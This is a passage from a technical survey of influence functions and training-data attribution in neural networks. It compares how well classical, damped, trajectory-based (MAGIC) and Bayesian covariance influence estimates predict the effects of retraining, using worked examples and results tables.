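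| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer data | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Small network, strength of concrete | 0.079 | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Small network, images of clothing | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| ResNet-20, colour photographs | 5.827 | 4.435 | 3.280 | 0.000 | 0.003 |
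| Two-layer transformer, English text | 57.9 | 30.8 | 61.7 | 5.0 | 3.3 |

For the neural networks, most of the difference comes from the first three parts. Bae and colleagues call these parts "gaps" rather than "errors" because each is the difference between the correct answers to two different questions. The transformer has the largest linearisation and solver errors, but they make up only about 5% of the total in its row.

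The warm-start gap is large because neural networks have many minima. On a quadratic loss with a flat valley, gradient descent converges to the point in the valley nearest its starting point, so two starting points can give different models even on the same data.

The non-convergence gap is easiest to see in a regular model. If we fit y = wx to the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 4) and stop at w = 0.9, further training without the third point raises w to 1, while further training on all three points raises it to 1.214. The effect of removal is the difference between these two results, −0.214, not the increase of 0.1 from the stopping point. The influence formula at w = 0.9 gives −0.279. The undamped PBRF gives −0.78, which has the right sign but is much too large, because it holds the predictions at their unfinished values and the third point supplies most of the curvature. So although the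 formula is an approximation to the PBRF, in this case it is closer to the effect of removal than the PBRF is.

Bae and colleagues tried the same subtraction on four datasets, continuing training once with the example and once without it, then taking the difference. Influence estimates had correlations of 0.52 to 0.92 with this difference, compared with 0.05 to 0.44 when they continued training only without the example. This is good evidence that much of the mismatch comes from unfinished training and not just a bad formula.

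The agreement with the PBRF itself is even closer. On five classifiers of handwritten digits, the correlations were between 0.81 and 0.99, whereas those with retraining from scratch ranged from −0.55 to 0.45. But the PBRF is defined as the quantity whose derivative the formula computes, so high agreement shows that the linear approximation and the solver work, not that the PBRF is useful to know. To test its usefulness, Bae and colleagues gave random labels to a tenth of a set of digits and inspected the examples with the largest self-influence first. Checking a fifth of the data uncovered over 80% of the wrong labels with either the PBRF or influence estimates. They compared this only with checking in random order, which is a weak baseline.

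More damping reduces the linearisation and solver errors because the parameters move less, but it widens the proximity gap. Removing more examples sharply increases the linearisation error. *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents the PBRF as a way to define influence without the classical assumptions. Researchers can also use the PBRF to test a method without retraining from scratch, as *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) does when it evaluates estimates for groups of examples against the nonlinear PBRF. If the first three gaps are large, a good score on such a test is weak evidence that the method predicts the effect of retraining.

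### How long a prediction stays valid

Schioppa and colleagues ask instead what happens if we continue training on the reweighted loss. They prove that there is a stationary point near the old one if we hold the parameters fixed along the Hessian's kernel, but training may never reach it.

To see why, follow the derivative of the parameters through training. Let w_t be the parameters after t steps of gradient descent with learning rate η_t, and let r_t be the derivative of w_t with respect to example i's weight. Differentiating one step gives

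r_{t+1} = (I − η_tH_t)r_t − η_t g_i(w_t),

where H_t is the Hessian of the loss on the current batch, and the last term appears only if the batch contains example i. The first term carries earlier changes forward. TracIn, a popular method that adds up gradient inner products over the course of training, omits H_t r_t. It therefore treats each step as if it had no effect on the gradients at later steps.

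A finite change in weight spreads in the same way. If two runs differ by a distance d before a step, the next step can multiply that distance by up to 1 + ηA, where A bounds the curvature, and the difference between the losses adds up to ηCε. Compounding these steps, Schioppa and colleagues bound the final distance by

Cεs(1 + e^(2As)),

where s is the sum of the learning rates. For any fixed number of steps, this is still proportional to ε. But the constant grows exponentially, so the range of ε for which a straight line is accurate may shrink as training continues.

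The bound is a worst case. In y = wx, the curvature is positive everywhere, so the distance between two runs settles at the distance between their minima. To measure how far runs separate in networks, Schioppa and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to classify the sentiment of film reviews, and trained a ResNet on colour photographs. They compared two runs from the same checkpoint, with the same batch order and other random choices, but gave 16 examples extra weight in one run. The distance between the runs grew exponentially, quickly at first and then more slowly. For BERT, the exponent in the slower phase was between 30 and 130 times the summed learning rate. Even at 30, adding 0.1 to that sum multiplies the distance by about 20.

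They then tested the predictions by reducing the weight of each of 32 training examples in turn, continuing training, and comparing the changes in loss on 16 test examples with the influence scores from the checkpoint. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps but soon fell and then fluctuated around zero. For the ResNet, the correlation started lower and fell steadily. They conclude that influence scores predict the effect of a limited amount of fine-tuning and that retraining from scratch is the wrong test.

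The PBRF's penalty on distance and a limit on training time produce similar models. On a quadratic loss, training for a time s (the summed learning rate) moves the parameters along a direction of curvature μ by (1 − e^(−μs))/μ per unit of gradient, while damping of strength λ moves them by 1/(μ + λ). If λ = 1/s, both factors are close to 1/μ in steep directions and equal s in flat ones, so stronger damping corresponds to a shorter run.

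A limited prediction can still be useful. Schioppa and colleagues tried to correct a model's mistakes by relabelling the 50 training examples most responsible for them and taking at most 50 fine-tuning steps. On BERT, this worked much better than relabelling random examples, but on the ResNet it raised the success rate by only about 2%.

### Differentiating through one training run

We can differentiate the training run that actually took place, without assuming that it ended near a particular point. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) do this exactly and need no inverse Hessian. They fix the initialisation, the data order and every other random choice, so the final model depends only on the example weights. They call this task single-model attribution because it concerns this particular model rather than one a new run would produce.

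Using the recurrence for r_t directly would take a separate vector for every training example. MAGIC works backwards from the query, so it needs only one vector, Δ. For plain gradient descent the steps are as follows:

1. Train the model and save enough states to reconstruct the run.
2. Set every example's score to zero and Δ to ∇φ at the final parameters.
3. Go back one training step. For each example in that step's batch, subtract η_tΔᵀg_i(w_t) from its score.
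4. Replace Δ with (I − η_tH_t)Δ and return to step 3 until the start of training.

The final scores are the influences of all the training examples on φ. For y = wx stopped at w = 1.2, this method gives the true rate of 0.116 as the step size goes to zero, whereas the inverse-Hessian formula gave 0.086. The method also needs no special treatment for a singular Hessian, because the training run determines how the parameters move along flat directions.

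One query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the data and retrained with the same random choices, the LDS was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for fine-tuning a language model with 2 billion parameters. The score falls as they remove more data, because the prediction is still a linear extrapolation from full weight to zero weight.

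The method also requires training to be smooth, meaning that small changes in the example weights barely change the derivative. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but then the scores do not cover the data used in those steps.

Long runs are a harder problem. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained small language models from scratch on web text and synthetic arithmetic. For a model with 86 million parameters trained for 30,518 steps, the backward vector grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step. Over the full run, growth of 0.4% per step compounds to a factor of about 10⁵³, far beyond the largest number 32-bit arithmetic can represent, and 44.7% of the scores were not finite. Limiting the size of the vector made every score finite, but the LDS was then only 0.17 to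 0.22. Stronger damping in the optimiser stopped the model from learning arithmetic at all.

Short windows worked much better. When Lee and colleagues differentiated through only 100 steps of a larger model's training, the LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99. On the smaller model, windows of 400 steps with smaller batches gave an LDS of −0.08. These results support the claim that predictions stay accurate for only a limited stretch of training, and they show that an exact derivative does not remove the limit. Even an exact derivative poorly predicts the effect of removing an example if the slope changes substantially as the example's weight is reduced to zero.

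The computation per query is easier to reduce. Differentiation is linear, so a backward pass that starts from a weighted sum of several queries' gradients returns the same weighted sum of their influence scores. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) use this in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*. They make a small number of such passes and pair each with a forward pass, which gives the inner products they need to estimate each query's scores from the combined ones. Their MAGE algorithm chooses combinations that keep the total squared error small, while SPELL gives each query equal importance and aims for a high LDS. Both outperformed the alternatives tested in the paper on an image classifier and a language model with 92 million parameters. Both approximate the same derivative as MAGIC, so their scores also depend on one run.

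That dependence can be strong. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers and found rank correlations of at most 0.09 between runs. Broader patterns did recur, such as worked arithmetic examples being consistently overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. To find out which particular document matters for models of this kind, and not only for one run, we have to consider many runs.

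### The distribution over training runs

Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat the trained model as a random draw whose distribution depends on the dataset. Removing an example changes this distribution, and they define the example's distributional influence as a measure of that change. We can compare the means of an observable, its variances, or the whole distributions, and the choice can change which example counts as most influential. In a one-dimensional regression, removing one example changed the average prediction most, but removing a different example changed the distribution most. Removing this second example shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs.

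This view also explains why a single retraining run is a poor test of leave-one-out predictions. Suppose that removing an example shifts the average loss on a query by a hundredth of the loss's standard deviation across runs. We would need about 80,000 independent runs with the example and another 80,000 without it for the shift to be twice its standard error. A method could predict the shift perfectly, and its predictions could still have almost no correlation with the changes measured from single runs.

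To predict the new distribution, we can train several models and move each by its own derivative r_t. The theorem of Mlodozeniec and colleagues, that r_t approaches the pseudo-inverse formula plus a component in the Hessian's kernel, applies to runs that converge to a local minimum. It rests on six assumptions:

1. The loss has bounded, slowly varying second derivatives, and example i's gradient is bounded and varies slowly too.
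2. The learning rates shrink, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite, while the sum of their squares is finite.
3. The parameters and their derivative r_t stay bounded during training.
4. At every local minimum, the gradient g_i lies in the range of the Hessian.
5. The non-zero eigenvalues at the minima stay above some positive number.
6. Continuous-time gradient descent from nearby points reaches the minima quickly enough.

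The learning-rate assumption makes the random steps follow continuous-time gradient descent in the long run. Close to a minimum, r then obeys

dr/dt = −Hr − g_i.

Along an eigenvector with curvature μ > 0, r settles at −1/μ times the component of g_i, whatever its earlier value. Along a direction in the kernel, Hr has zero component, and so does g_i by assumption 4, so the component of r stays at the value it accumulated earlier in training. Together these components give −H⁺g_i plus a vector in the kernel.

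The theorem does not require convexity, a unique minimum or an invertible Hessian. It therefore justifies using the pseudo-inverse for a singular model whose flat directions come only from symmetries, if the observable depends only on the network's predictions. It does not determine the kernel component, which matters for queries that the training data leave undetermined. It also does not apply to crossing minima or runs that end at saddles.

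A finite training run may also stop long before the formula applies, because real networks have many directions with tiny curvature, and these converge slowly. A direction with curvature 0.001, for example, needs a summed learning rate of about 3,000 to come within 5% of its final value. On the concrete-strength task, however, the correlation between the exact derivative and the pseudo-inverse formula reached about 90% late in training, and it was higher with smaller learning rates. The theorem also takes the derivative before letting training time go to infinity, so it does not establish how small a change in an example's weight must be for the prediction to hold. The growing distances that Schioppa and colleagues measured therefore remain a problem for removing a whole example.

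Mlodozeniec and colleagues give a second justification that does not follow the training path. They assume that the trained parameters have a probability density proportional to e^(−κL(w)), where a large κ concentrates them near the global minima. If we shift each draw from this density slightly to imitate the effect of reweighting example i, the pseudo-inverse formula gives the best shift in the limit of large κ, up to terms of order ε². This result requires example i to have the same loss at every global minimum, which is true if the minima differ only by symmetries but can fail if they represent different functions. Moving along a flat direction makes no difference to this order, so the result does not determine the kernel component either.

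### Choosing the counterfactual

These answers differ even when the model is not singular. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) define an influence by three choices: the behaviour we measure, the change we make to an example, and the training process that turns this change into a new model. They tested each choice on images of clothing with regularised logistic regression, which has a single minimum, so they could compute the reference rankings accurately.

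With the change and the training process fixed, measuring the score for a query's correct class instead of its loss gave a significantly different ranking of the training examples. Removing an example and increasing its weight also gave different rankings, and the difference depended on the size of the increase. Five gradient steps ranked the examples much as one step did, but the inverse-Hessian ranking was almost unrelated to the one-step ranking. Disagreement between two methods is therefore evidence of inaccuracy only if they estimate the same counterfactual. When Li and colleagues fixed the change, the training process and the measured quantity, the remaining disagreement was approximation error, which grew with the size of the change.

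The main methods target the following counterfactuals. Those that use a slight change in weight predict removal by extending the slope.

| Method | Change to the example | Model whose behaviour the score describes |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | Remove it | The result of a new training run |
| Inverse Hessian | Change its weight slightly | The stationary point next to the old one |
| Pseudo-inverse or truncation | Change its weight slightly | A nearby stationary point, with no movement along the discarded directions |
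| Damped Hessian | Change its weight slightly | The result of retraining from the old parameters with a penalty on distance |
| Damped Gauss–Newton | Change its weight slightly | The PBRF, which stays close to the old predictions and parameters |
| Plain gradient inner product | Take one gradient step on it | The old model after that step |
| MAGIC | Change its weight slightly | The result of the same run with the same random choices |
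| Distributional attribution | Remove it | The distribution of models over many runs |

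## How influence estimates compare with retraining

We can check an influence score by retraining the model on altered data and measuring what changes. A leave-one-out test removes one example at a time, while the linear datamodeling score (LDS) is based on removing large random groups of examples.

### Leave-one-out tests

A typical leave-one-out test has four steps:

1. Train a model, choose a query, and compute the influence of every training example on the query's loss.
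2. Select some training examples, usually those with the largest scores.
3. Retrain without each of them in turn and record the change in the query's loss.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual changes.

The Pearson correlation between the influence estimates and the retraining results is 1 if the pairs of values lie exactly on a rising line, and the Spearman correlation is 1 if both sets of values have the same order. Both correlations can be 1 even if every estimate is ten times too small.

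If each retraining run starts from scratch with a new seed (new random choices), the query's loss will change even if we remove nothing. Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error into two parts:

average of (prediction − outcome)² = (prediction − average outcome)² + variance of the outcome.

The averages and the variance are over training runs on the same data. A better attribution method can reduce the first part but not the second. In the earlier case, where the effect of removing one example is about a hundredth of the standard deviation between seeds, even a perfect method would have a correlation of only about 0.01 with the results of single runs. Averaging 50 runs for each example would raise this to 0.07.

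### The linear datamodeling score

Removing many examples at once has a larger effect, which is easier to distinguish from seed noise. The LDS takes the following steps:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data, all of the same size.
2. Train a model on each subset, preferably with several seeds, and average the query's loss.
3. Predict each result by adding up the predicted effects of the examples left out.
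4. Compute the Spearman correlation between predictions and results over the subsets, and average it over queries.

Hong and colleagues retrained on 100 random halves of their 1,617 images, using 50 seeds for each half. If the effects of removing individual examples are additive, the total effects of removing random halves vary about 20 times as much as the effects of removing single examples. In the case above, a perfect method would then score about 0.8.

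Removing half the data is a much larger change than the small reweighting that the formula describes, so a low LDS may reflect either a wrong derivative or a poor extrapolation. Ilyas and Engstrom fix every random choice in training, which eliminates seed noise and lets them remove as little as 1% of the data. Chen and colleagues show that if effects add up and training is deterministic, the Pearson correlation over random subsets equals the correlation between the estimated and exact influences of individual examples. The LDS then approximates a noise-free leave-one-out test on the whole dataset.

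### The first tests on a neural network

Koh and Liang first tested the formula on logistic regression, with 55,000 images of handwritten digits and 7,840 parameters. For one misclassified test image, they removed each of the 500 most influential training images in turn, and the predicted and actual changes matched closely. Without a penalty, the softmax symmetry would give this classifier at least 784 flat directions, but Koh and Liang included one, which gives all these directions some curvature. The test therefore confirms the formula where its assumptions hold, but doesn't show whether it works for singular models.

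In "Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions", Koh and Liang trained a small convolutional image classifier with 2,616 parameters on a tenth of the MNIST training set for 500,000 steps. The network had not converged; another 500,000 steps lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. Its Hessian was not positive definite, so they added damping of 0.01. They then removed each of the 100 most influential training images in turn and continued training from the old parameters for 30,000 steps. The Pearson correlation between the predicted and actual changes in test loss was 0.86.

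This test was easier than retraining from scratch. Continuing from the old parameters avoids most of the warm-start gap that Bae and colleagues later measured. Unfinished training also affects the correlation less than we might expect, because extra training lowers the loss whichever image we remove, and a correlation ignores any shift that is the same for all images. Koh and Liang reported only one damping value, so we cannot tell from this test how much the result depends on it.

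In another experiment, Koh and Liang trained a linear classifier with the hinge loss, which is zero for confidently correct predictions and rises linearly for the rest. Its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it does not exist, so the formula got all its curvature from the penalty and greatly overestimated the effects of removing training examples. They then kept the same trained classifier but used a smoothed hinge loss in the formula, and the estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes. Since the classifier and the retraining results were the same, the error must have come from the missing curvature.

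### Depth, width and weight decay

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi tested when Koh and Liang's result holds. They began with a dataset of 150 iris flowers and a network with one hidden layer of five ReLU units, small enough that they could compute the Hessian exactly. They trained the network for 60,000 steps. Then, for each flower in the most influential sixth of the training set, they removed that flower alone and trained for 7,500 more steps. With weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the parameters, the Spearman correlation between the influence estimates and the retraining results was 0.97. Without it, the Hessian was singular, so they added damping of 0.001, and the correlation fell to 0.51.

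Singularity is only one possible explanation for these errors, because removing weight decay has other effects too. A classifier that fits its training data perfectly can keep lowering its loss by enlarging its parameters, so without weight decay, training may never reach a minimum. The parameters can also move further when an example is removed, which makes a linear prediction less accurate. Zero eigenvalues that come from symmetries should do little harm, so directions with small but non-zero curvature are a more likely cause. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because weight decay affects all the factors involved.

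Larger networks also gave worse results. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and increasing the depth to eight layers also lowered it considerably. Basu and colleagues partly attribute the effect of depth to the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, which grew as they added layers. This explanation concerns directions of high curvature, where a linear approximation soon becomes inaccurate, rather than flat ones. In one deeper network, increasing the weight decay from 0.03 to 0.075 reduced the curvature and raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.72.

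They then tested standard image classifiers on handwritten digits and small colour photographs. For the test image with the highest loss, they removed each of the 40 most influential training images in turn and continued training for 6% of the original number of steps. The table gives the Pearson correlations.

| Network | Digits, weight decay | Digits, no weight decay | Photographs, weight decay | Photographs, no weight decay |
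|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.95 | 0.41 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| VGG13 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| VGG14 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.32 |

The two smallest networks did best with weight decay and much worse without it. But in four of the eleven comparisons, the correlation was higher without weight decay. If flat directions were the main problem, weight decay should have helped more consistently. However, each entry is based on a single test image, and for the small convolutional network, the Spearman correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images, even with weight decay.

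Basu and colleagues also ran the comparison on ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images and a network of about 25 million parameters. For two test images, they removed each of the 50 most influential training images in turn and trained for two more epochs. The correlations were below 0.15. But training for two more epochs without removing anything lowered the loss on one test image by 0.68, and they doubt that removing one image in 1.2 million has a measurable effect. The measurements were so noisy that the low correlations are weak evidence against the formula.

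### The dispute over fragility

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the iris experiment 50 times for each network size. They found no significant effect of depth or width on the Spearman correlation, and attributed the earlier finding to a lack of statistical testing.

However, they retrained only the last layer and computed influence only for its parameters. With the earlier layers fixed, the problem reduces to logistic regression on fixed features, and its loss is convex however deep the network is. Their test therefore excludes most of the ways depth could worsen the predictions. On the larger image datasets, they also saw the correlation fall sharply as networks grew.

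Epifano and colleagues' criticism of the tests is more convincing. Two of their experiments gave a Spearman correlation of about 0.85, but the predictions matched the actual changes apart from scale in one and differed greatly from them in the other. When they continued training on handwritten digits without one example, the test loss jumped around, which suggests that the parameters had left the old minimum. They conclude that low correlations in such tests do not show that influence scores are inaccurate. By the same reasoning, high correlations are weak evidence that the scores are accurate.

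Hong and colleagues' later results support the finding about depth better than the one about width. They computed influence for all layers and averaged over 50 seeds. Deeper networks had a lower LDS with every curvature matrix, while changes in width had only small effects.

### Language models with known training data

Retraining a language model for each training example would take too much compute. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore tested whether influence scores find the sentences from which a model learned a particular property, such as a grammatical rule or a fact. They trained GPT-2-type models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. The test has four steps:

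1. Separate the training sentences that contain the property from the rest.
2. Train one model on all the text and another, from the same initial parameters, without those sentences.
3. Keep the test questions that only the first model answers correctly. For example, it must rate "The boy hurt himself" as more likely than "The boy hurt herself".
4. Rank training sentences by how much more they help the correct version than the incorrect one, and count how many of the top ten contain the property.

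The comparison covers gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC, all applied to compressed gradients scaled to the same length. Gradient similarity uses no curvature. TrackStar replaces the Hessian with a matrix built from training and query gradients, much like S.

The results varied widely between grammatical properties. For quantifiers after "there are", as in "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten sentences contained the property with the largest training set. The best figure was about 50% for both question structure and words like "anymore" that usually need a negative, and 30% for reflexives such as "himself". K-FAC did best on all four properties.

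For comparison, Sindlinger and colleagues used BM25, a standard search formula that ranks sentences by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. It found reflexives perfectly because the relevant sentences contain the same pronouns as the query. It matched the best influence method on question structure and did worse on the other two properties.

Facts were harder to trace. The best precision was 35% for a model trained on mixed public-domain and openly licensed text and 26% for one trained on Wikipedia, with TrackStar slightly ahead of K-FAC. BM25 did worse, but the ranking in step 4 puts it at a disadvantage because it subtracts the score for an incorrect sentence from the score for the correct one. With "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", the shared words cancel and only the match with the country remains. BM25 improved substantially when the ranking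 used only the score for the correct sentence.

Facts are also hard to isolate in the training data. For facts that Wikipedia supported, removing the relevant sentences lowered accuracy only from 20.5% to 17.3%, so the model can evidently learn or guess some facts from other text.

Many high-scoring sentences without the target property were still related to it. For "The boy hurt himself", a related sentence might be "The boy hurt his knee". For facts, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences on Wikipedia named only one of the two entities, such as Paris without France, and only 19% named both. About 22% were fragments without a main verb, such as a place and a date. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments' high scores to scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a short text. A few sentences shared only the relation, such as "capital of", with the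 query.

The scores may be right despite the low precision. A sentence that mentions only Paris may really have helped the model learn where Paris is, but Sindlinger and colleagues did not test this by removing the high-scoring sentences and retraining. They also trained with only one seed. At each training size, one model provides the scores for all four grammatical properties, so the rank of its Hessian cannot by itself explain why precision is 86% for one property and 30% for another. Gradient similarity was the weakest method overall, which suggests that using curvature helps. But the study did not vary the damping, so it does not show how much the treatment of flat directions matters.

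### When exact derivatives predict retraining

MAGIC needs no inverse Hessian, so it can show how well linear predictions work in singular models. In the tests by Ilyas and Engstrom where MAGIC's LDS was above 0.95, TRAK and EK-FAC reached at most about 0.25 on the image classifier and did no better than chance on the language model. The TRAK and EK-FAC predictions were also of the wrong order of magnitude.

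The language model is a useful test because Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned it with LoRA, which adds the product of two small matrices to a layer's parameters and trains only those matrices. This product has the same continuous symmetry as the attention matrices discussed earlier, so the fine-tuned parameters are not identifiable. The high LDS shows that accurate linear predictions are possible in such a model. This is not enough to conclude that singularity caused the poor results of TRAK and EK-FAC, because, unlike MAGIC, those methods ignore the order of the data and the details of the optimiser, and use approximate curvature.

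Over the full training runs that Lee and colleagues tested, MAGIC's LDS was indistinguishable from chance, with 12 retrained subsets for each of two seeds. They placed the successful 100-step windows at four points in the larger model's training, when it could solve 0, 17, 89 and 174 of the 200 arithmetic test problems. The LDS was at least 0.99 at three of these points and lower at the fourth, where the skill was just appearing. On the same retrained subsets, a plain gradient inner product had an LDS near zero.

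The architecture has the same symmetries in a short window as in a full run, so symmetry alone cannot explain why only the short windows worked. In plain gradient descent, MAGIC's backward vector does not change along directions of zero curvature, but it grows along directions of negative or very large positive curvature. Zero curvature therefore does not explain the exponential growth over full runs, although the optimiser used in practice is more complicated.

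Lee and colleagues could not isolate the effect of window length because they fixed the amount of data in each window, so more steps meant smaller batches. On the smaller model, the LDS was between 0.90 and 0.99 with large batches, but the estimates failed for windows with more steps and smaller batches. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) examines related methods that approximate the derivative along a training run. It finds that the learning rate and the length of the run govern the error of the attribution algorithm itself. This fits the exponential bound by Schioppa and colleagues. The largest error in the study came from the training configuration, and a version of the score designed for the AdamW optimiser reduced it.

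Predictions for whole categories of training data may be more reliable. Lee and colleagues removed each of four kinds of arithmetic text from a stretch of training, using three seeds for each. When they removed worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of text at random. It solved 126 when they removed simple arithmetic facts, 139 when they removed code and about 144 when they removed verbal explanations. The order of these effects matches how often each kind of text appeared among the highest and lowest influence scores. But the comparison covers only four categories, and the worked examples had the same format as the test problems.

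### How much of the error comes from singularity

Influence estimates can have errors even when the Hessian is invertible. In the regularised logistic regression that Li and colleagues tested, the Hessian is positive definite, yet the inverse-Hessian rankings became less accurate for larger changes in weight. Nonlinearity alone can therefore cause errors, as it did when we fitted a line to three points.

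Inaccurate curvature is another established cause. Hong and colleagues kept the trained networks and the retraining results fixed and changed only the curvature matrix, so seed noise and unfinished training cannot explain why the exact Hessian generally beat K-FAC. But the LDS also fell with depth when they used the exact Hessian. Deeper networks may be more nonlinear, or further from a minimum after the same 100 epochs. The pseudo-inverse may also discard more of their useful directions, but Hong and colleagues could not test this because they used only one threshold for discarding directions.

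The best evidence that small eigenvalues matter comes from varying the damping strength λ. In one test by Wang, Deng and colleagues, changing λ alone tripled the LDS. This does not show that a singular Hessian caused the original problem, because increasing λ also reduces the effect of numerical errors and corresponds to a shorter training run, which may be closer to what happens in retraining.

None of these experiments varies the number of zero eigenvalues while holding everything else fixed. One experiment could do this by fixing the output parameters of one class in a softmax classifier at zero. The classifier could still represent the same predictions, but its Hessian would lose the zero eigenvalues that come from the softmax symmetry. If the theory is right, this should barely change the accuracy of pseudo-inverse scores, apart from any effect on the training path. A second experiment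 could add a feature that is always zero in the training data, then use queries where it is nonzero. The training data would not determine the predictions for those queries, so their losses after retraining would depend on the initial parameters, and no choice of damping could make the scores predict them.

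## Replacing the inverse Hessian with a posterior covariance

The repairs described so far keep a single set of trained parameters and replace H⁻¹ with a better-behaved matrix. We can instead take a probability distribution over parameters and ask how the average of an observable changes when an example gets more weight. This change is given by a covariance, which we can compute without a Hessian.

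### Influence as a covariance

Suppose that the parameters have a probability density proportional to

π(w) e^(−β_1ℓ_1(w) − … − β_nℓ_n(w)),

where π is a prior distribution. If every loss is a negative log-likelihood and every weight is 1, this is the Bayesian posterior. The average of φ is a ratio of two integrals:

E[φ] = ∫ φ(w) π(w) e^(−Σ_j β_jℓ_j(w)) dw / ∫ π(w) e^(−Σ_j β_jℓ_j(w)) dw.

Differentiating with respect to β_i puts an extra factor of −ℓ_i(w) inside each integral. With all the weights at 1, the quotient rule then gives

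∂E[φ]/∂β_i = −E[ℓ_iφ] + E[ℓ_i]E[φ] = −Cov(ℓ_i, φ).

Kreer and colleagues call this the Bayesian influence function (BIF). We can see where the covariance comes from by giving example i a little extra weight ε. This multiplies the density at each w by e^(−εℓ_i(w)), so probability moves towards parameters that fit example i well. If φ also tends to be low at those parameters, its average falls.

The derivation differentiates only with respect to the weights on the losses, so the losses don't have to be smooth functions of w. It therefore applies to the absolute loss that defines the median, even though that loss violates the classical smoothness assumption.

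Statisticians knew this identity long before anyone applied it to neural networks. Iba cites versions going back to 1996, under the name local case sensitivity. Giordano and Broderick (2024), in *The Bayesian Infinitesimal Jackknife for Variance*, used it to estimate how much a posterior average would vary if we collected a new dataset. They draw one set of posterior samples, compute n times the covariance for each example, and take the variance of the results, whereas the usual bootstrap requires a separate sampling run for each resampled dataset. Iba arranged the covariances between log-likelihoods in a matrix and studied the corresponding W-kernel. Kreer and colleagues adapted the idea to a single trained network.

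### The regular case

In a regular model with plenty of data, the posterior is approximately Gaussian, with mean ŵ and covariance H⁻¹. If we expand ℓ_i and φ to second order around ŵ, the covariance under this Gaussian gives

BIF ≈ −∇φᵀH⁻¹g_i − ½ tr(H_φH⁻¹H_iH⁻¹),

where H_φ and H_i are the Hessians of the observable and of example i's loss. The leading term is the classical influence. Since H grows in proportion to n, this term shrinks like 1/n and the trace term like 1/n². Third derivatives and the posterior's departure from a Gaussian add other corrections of the same order as the trace term.

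With little data, the correction can reverse the sign of the predicted influence. If we fit y = wx to the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 4) with a flat prior and unit noise, the posterior is exactly Gaussian with variance 1/14. The classical formula predicts that removing (2, 2) will lower the loss on (3, 4) by 0.066. The trace term adds 0.092, so the BIF predicts a rise of 0.026.

Both signs are correct because the observables differ. Removing (2, 2) moves the fitted line closer to (3, 4), which lowers the loss there. But it also widens the posterior, and the loss averaged over a wider range of slopes is higher. If we recompute the posterior without (2, 2), the average loss on (3, 4) rises by 0.070. When the observable is w itself, H_φ is zero, and in this example the BIF equals the classical influence exactly.

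We can also use the posterior to estimate how the influence changes as we remove an example. Iba gives the second derivative of E[φ] with respect to two weights as a third-order cumulant, the average of the product of φ, ℓ_i and ℓ_j after subtracting each one's mean. The first-order prediction for the change in w after removing (3, 4) was −0.077. Adding the second-order term gives −0.126, which is closer to the true value of −0.214.

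The classical limit still requires a regular model. Giordano and Broderick prove that their variance estimate converges to the correct value if the number of parameters stays fixed as the data grow, the likelihood has a single strict optimum, and the information matrix there is positive definite. They also find that the estimate is generally inconsistent when the number of parameters grows with the data and the posterior for some of them never narrows. They show this for models with a separate effect for each group of observations, not for neural networks. Still, it shows that replacing a Hessian with a covariance does not remove the difficulties of having many parameters.

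To study one trained network, Kreer and colleagues use a local posterior, with density proportional to

e^(−L(w) − (γ/2)‖w − ŵ‖²).

The second term keeps the parameters close to ŵ, and γ sets how strongly. If ŵ is a minimum and H + γI is positive definite, the Gaussian approximation has covariance (H + γI)⁻¹. The leading term of the local BIF is therefore

−∇φᵀ(H + γI)⁻¹g_i,

which is the damped influence with λ = γ.

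### Why a singular Hessian causes no division by zero

The covariance exists whenever the distribution has finite total mass and both ℓ_i and φ have finite variance under it. Both conditions can hold even when the Hessian is singular. For y = abx with a flat prior, the total mass is infinite because the valley of minima extends to infinity, but any positive γ makes it finite. The parameters then vary more along flat directions than along steep ones, and the covariance accounts for this without inverting a matrix.

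The case of crossing minima shows what we gain. For y = abx at the origin, fitted to the contradictory points (1, 1) and (1, −1), the pseudo-inverse and damped formulas gave an influence of 0. Expanding the two losses in powers of ab gives

BIF of point 1 on the loss on point 2 = Var(ab) − ¼ Var(a²b²).

For large γ, the parameters a and b are nearly independent with variance 1/γ, so the BIF is about 1/γ². In the expansion above, this value comes entirely from the trace term. The BIF has the correct sign, because extra weight on point 1 raises the loss on point 2. But its size depends on γ:

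| Localisation strength γ | BIF of point 1 on the loss on point 2 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 0.0001 |

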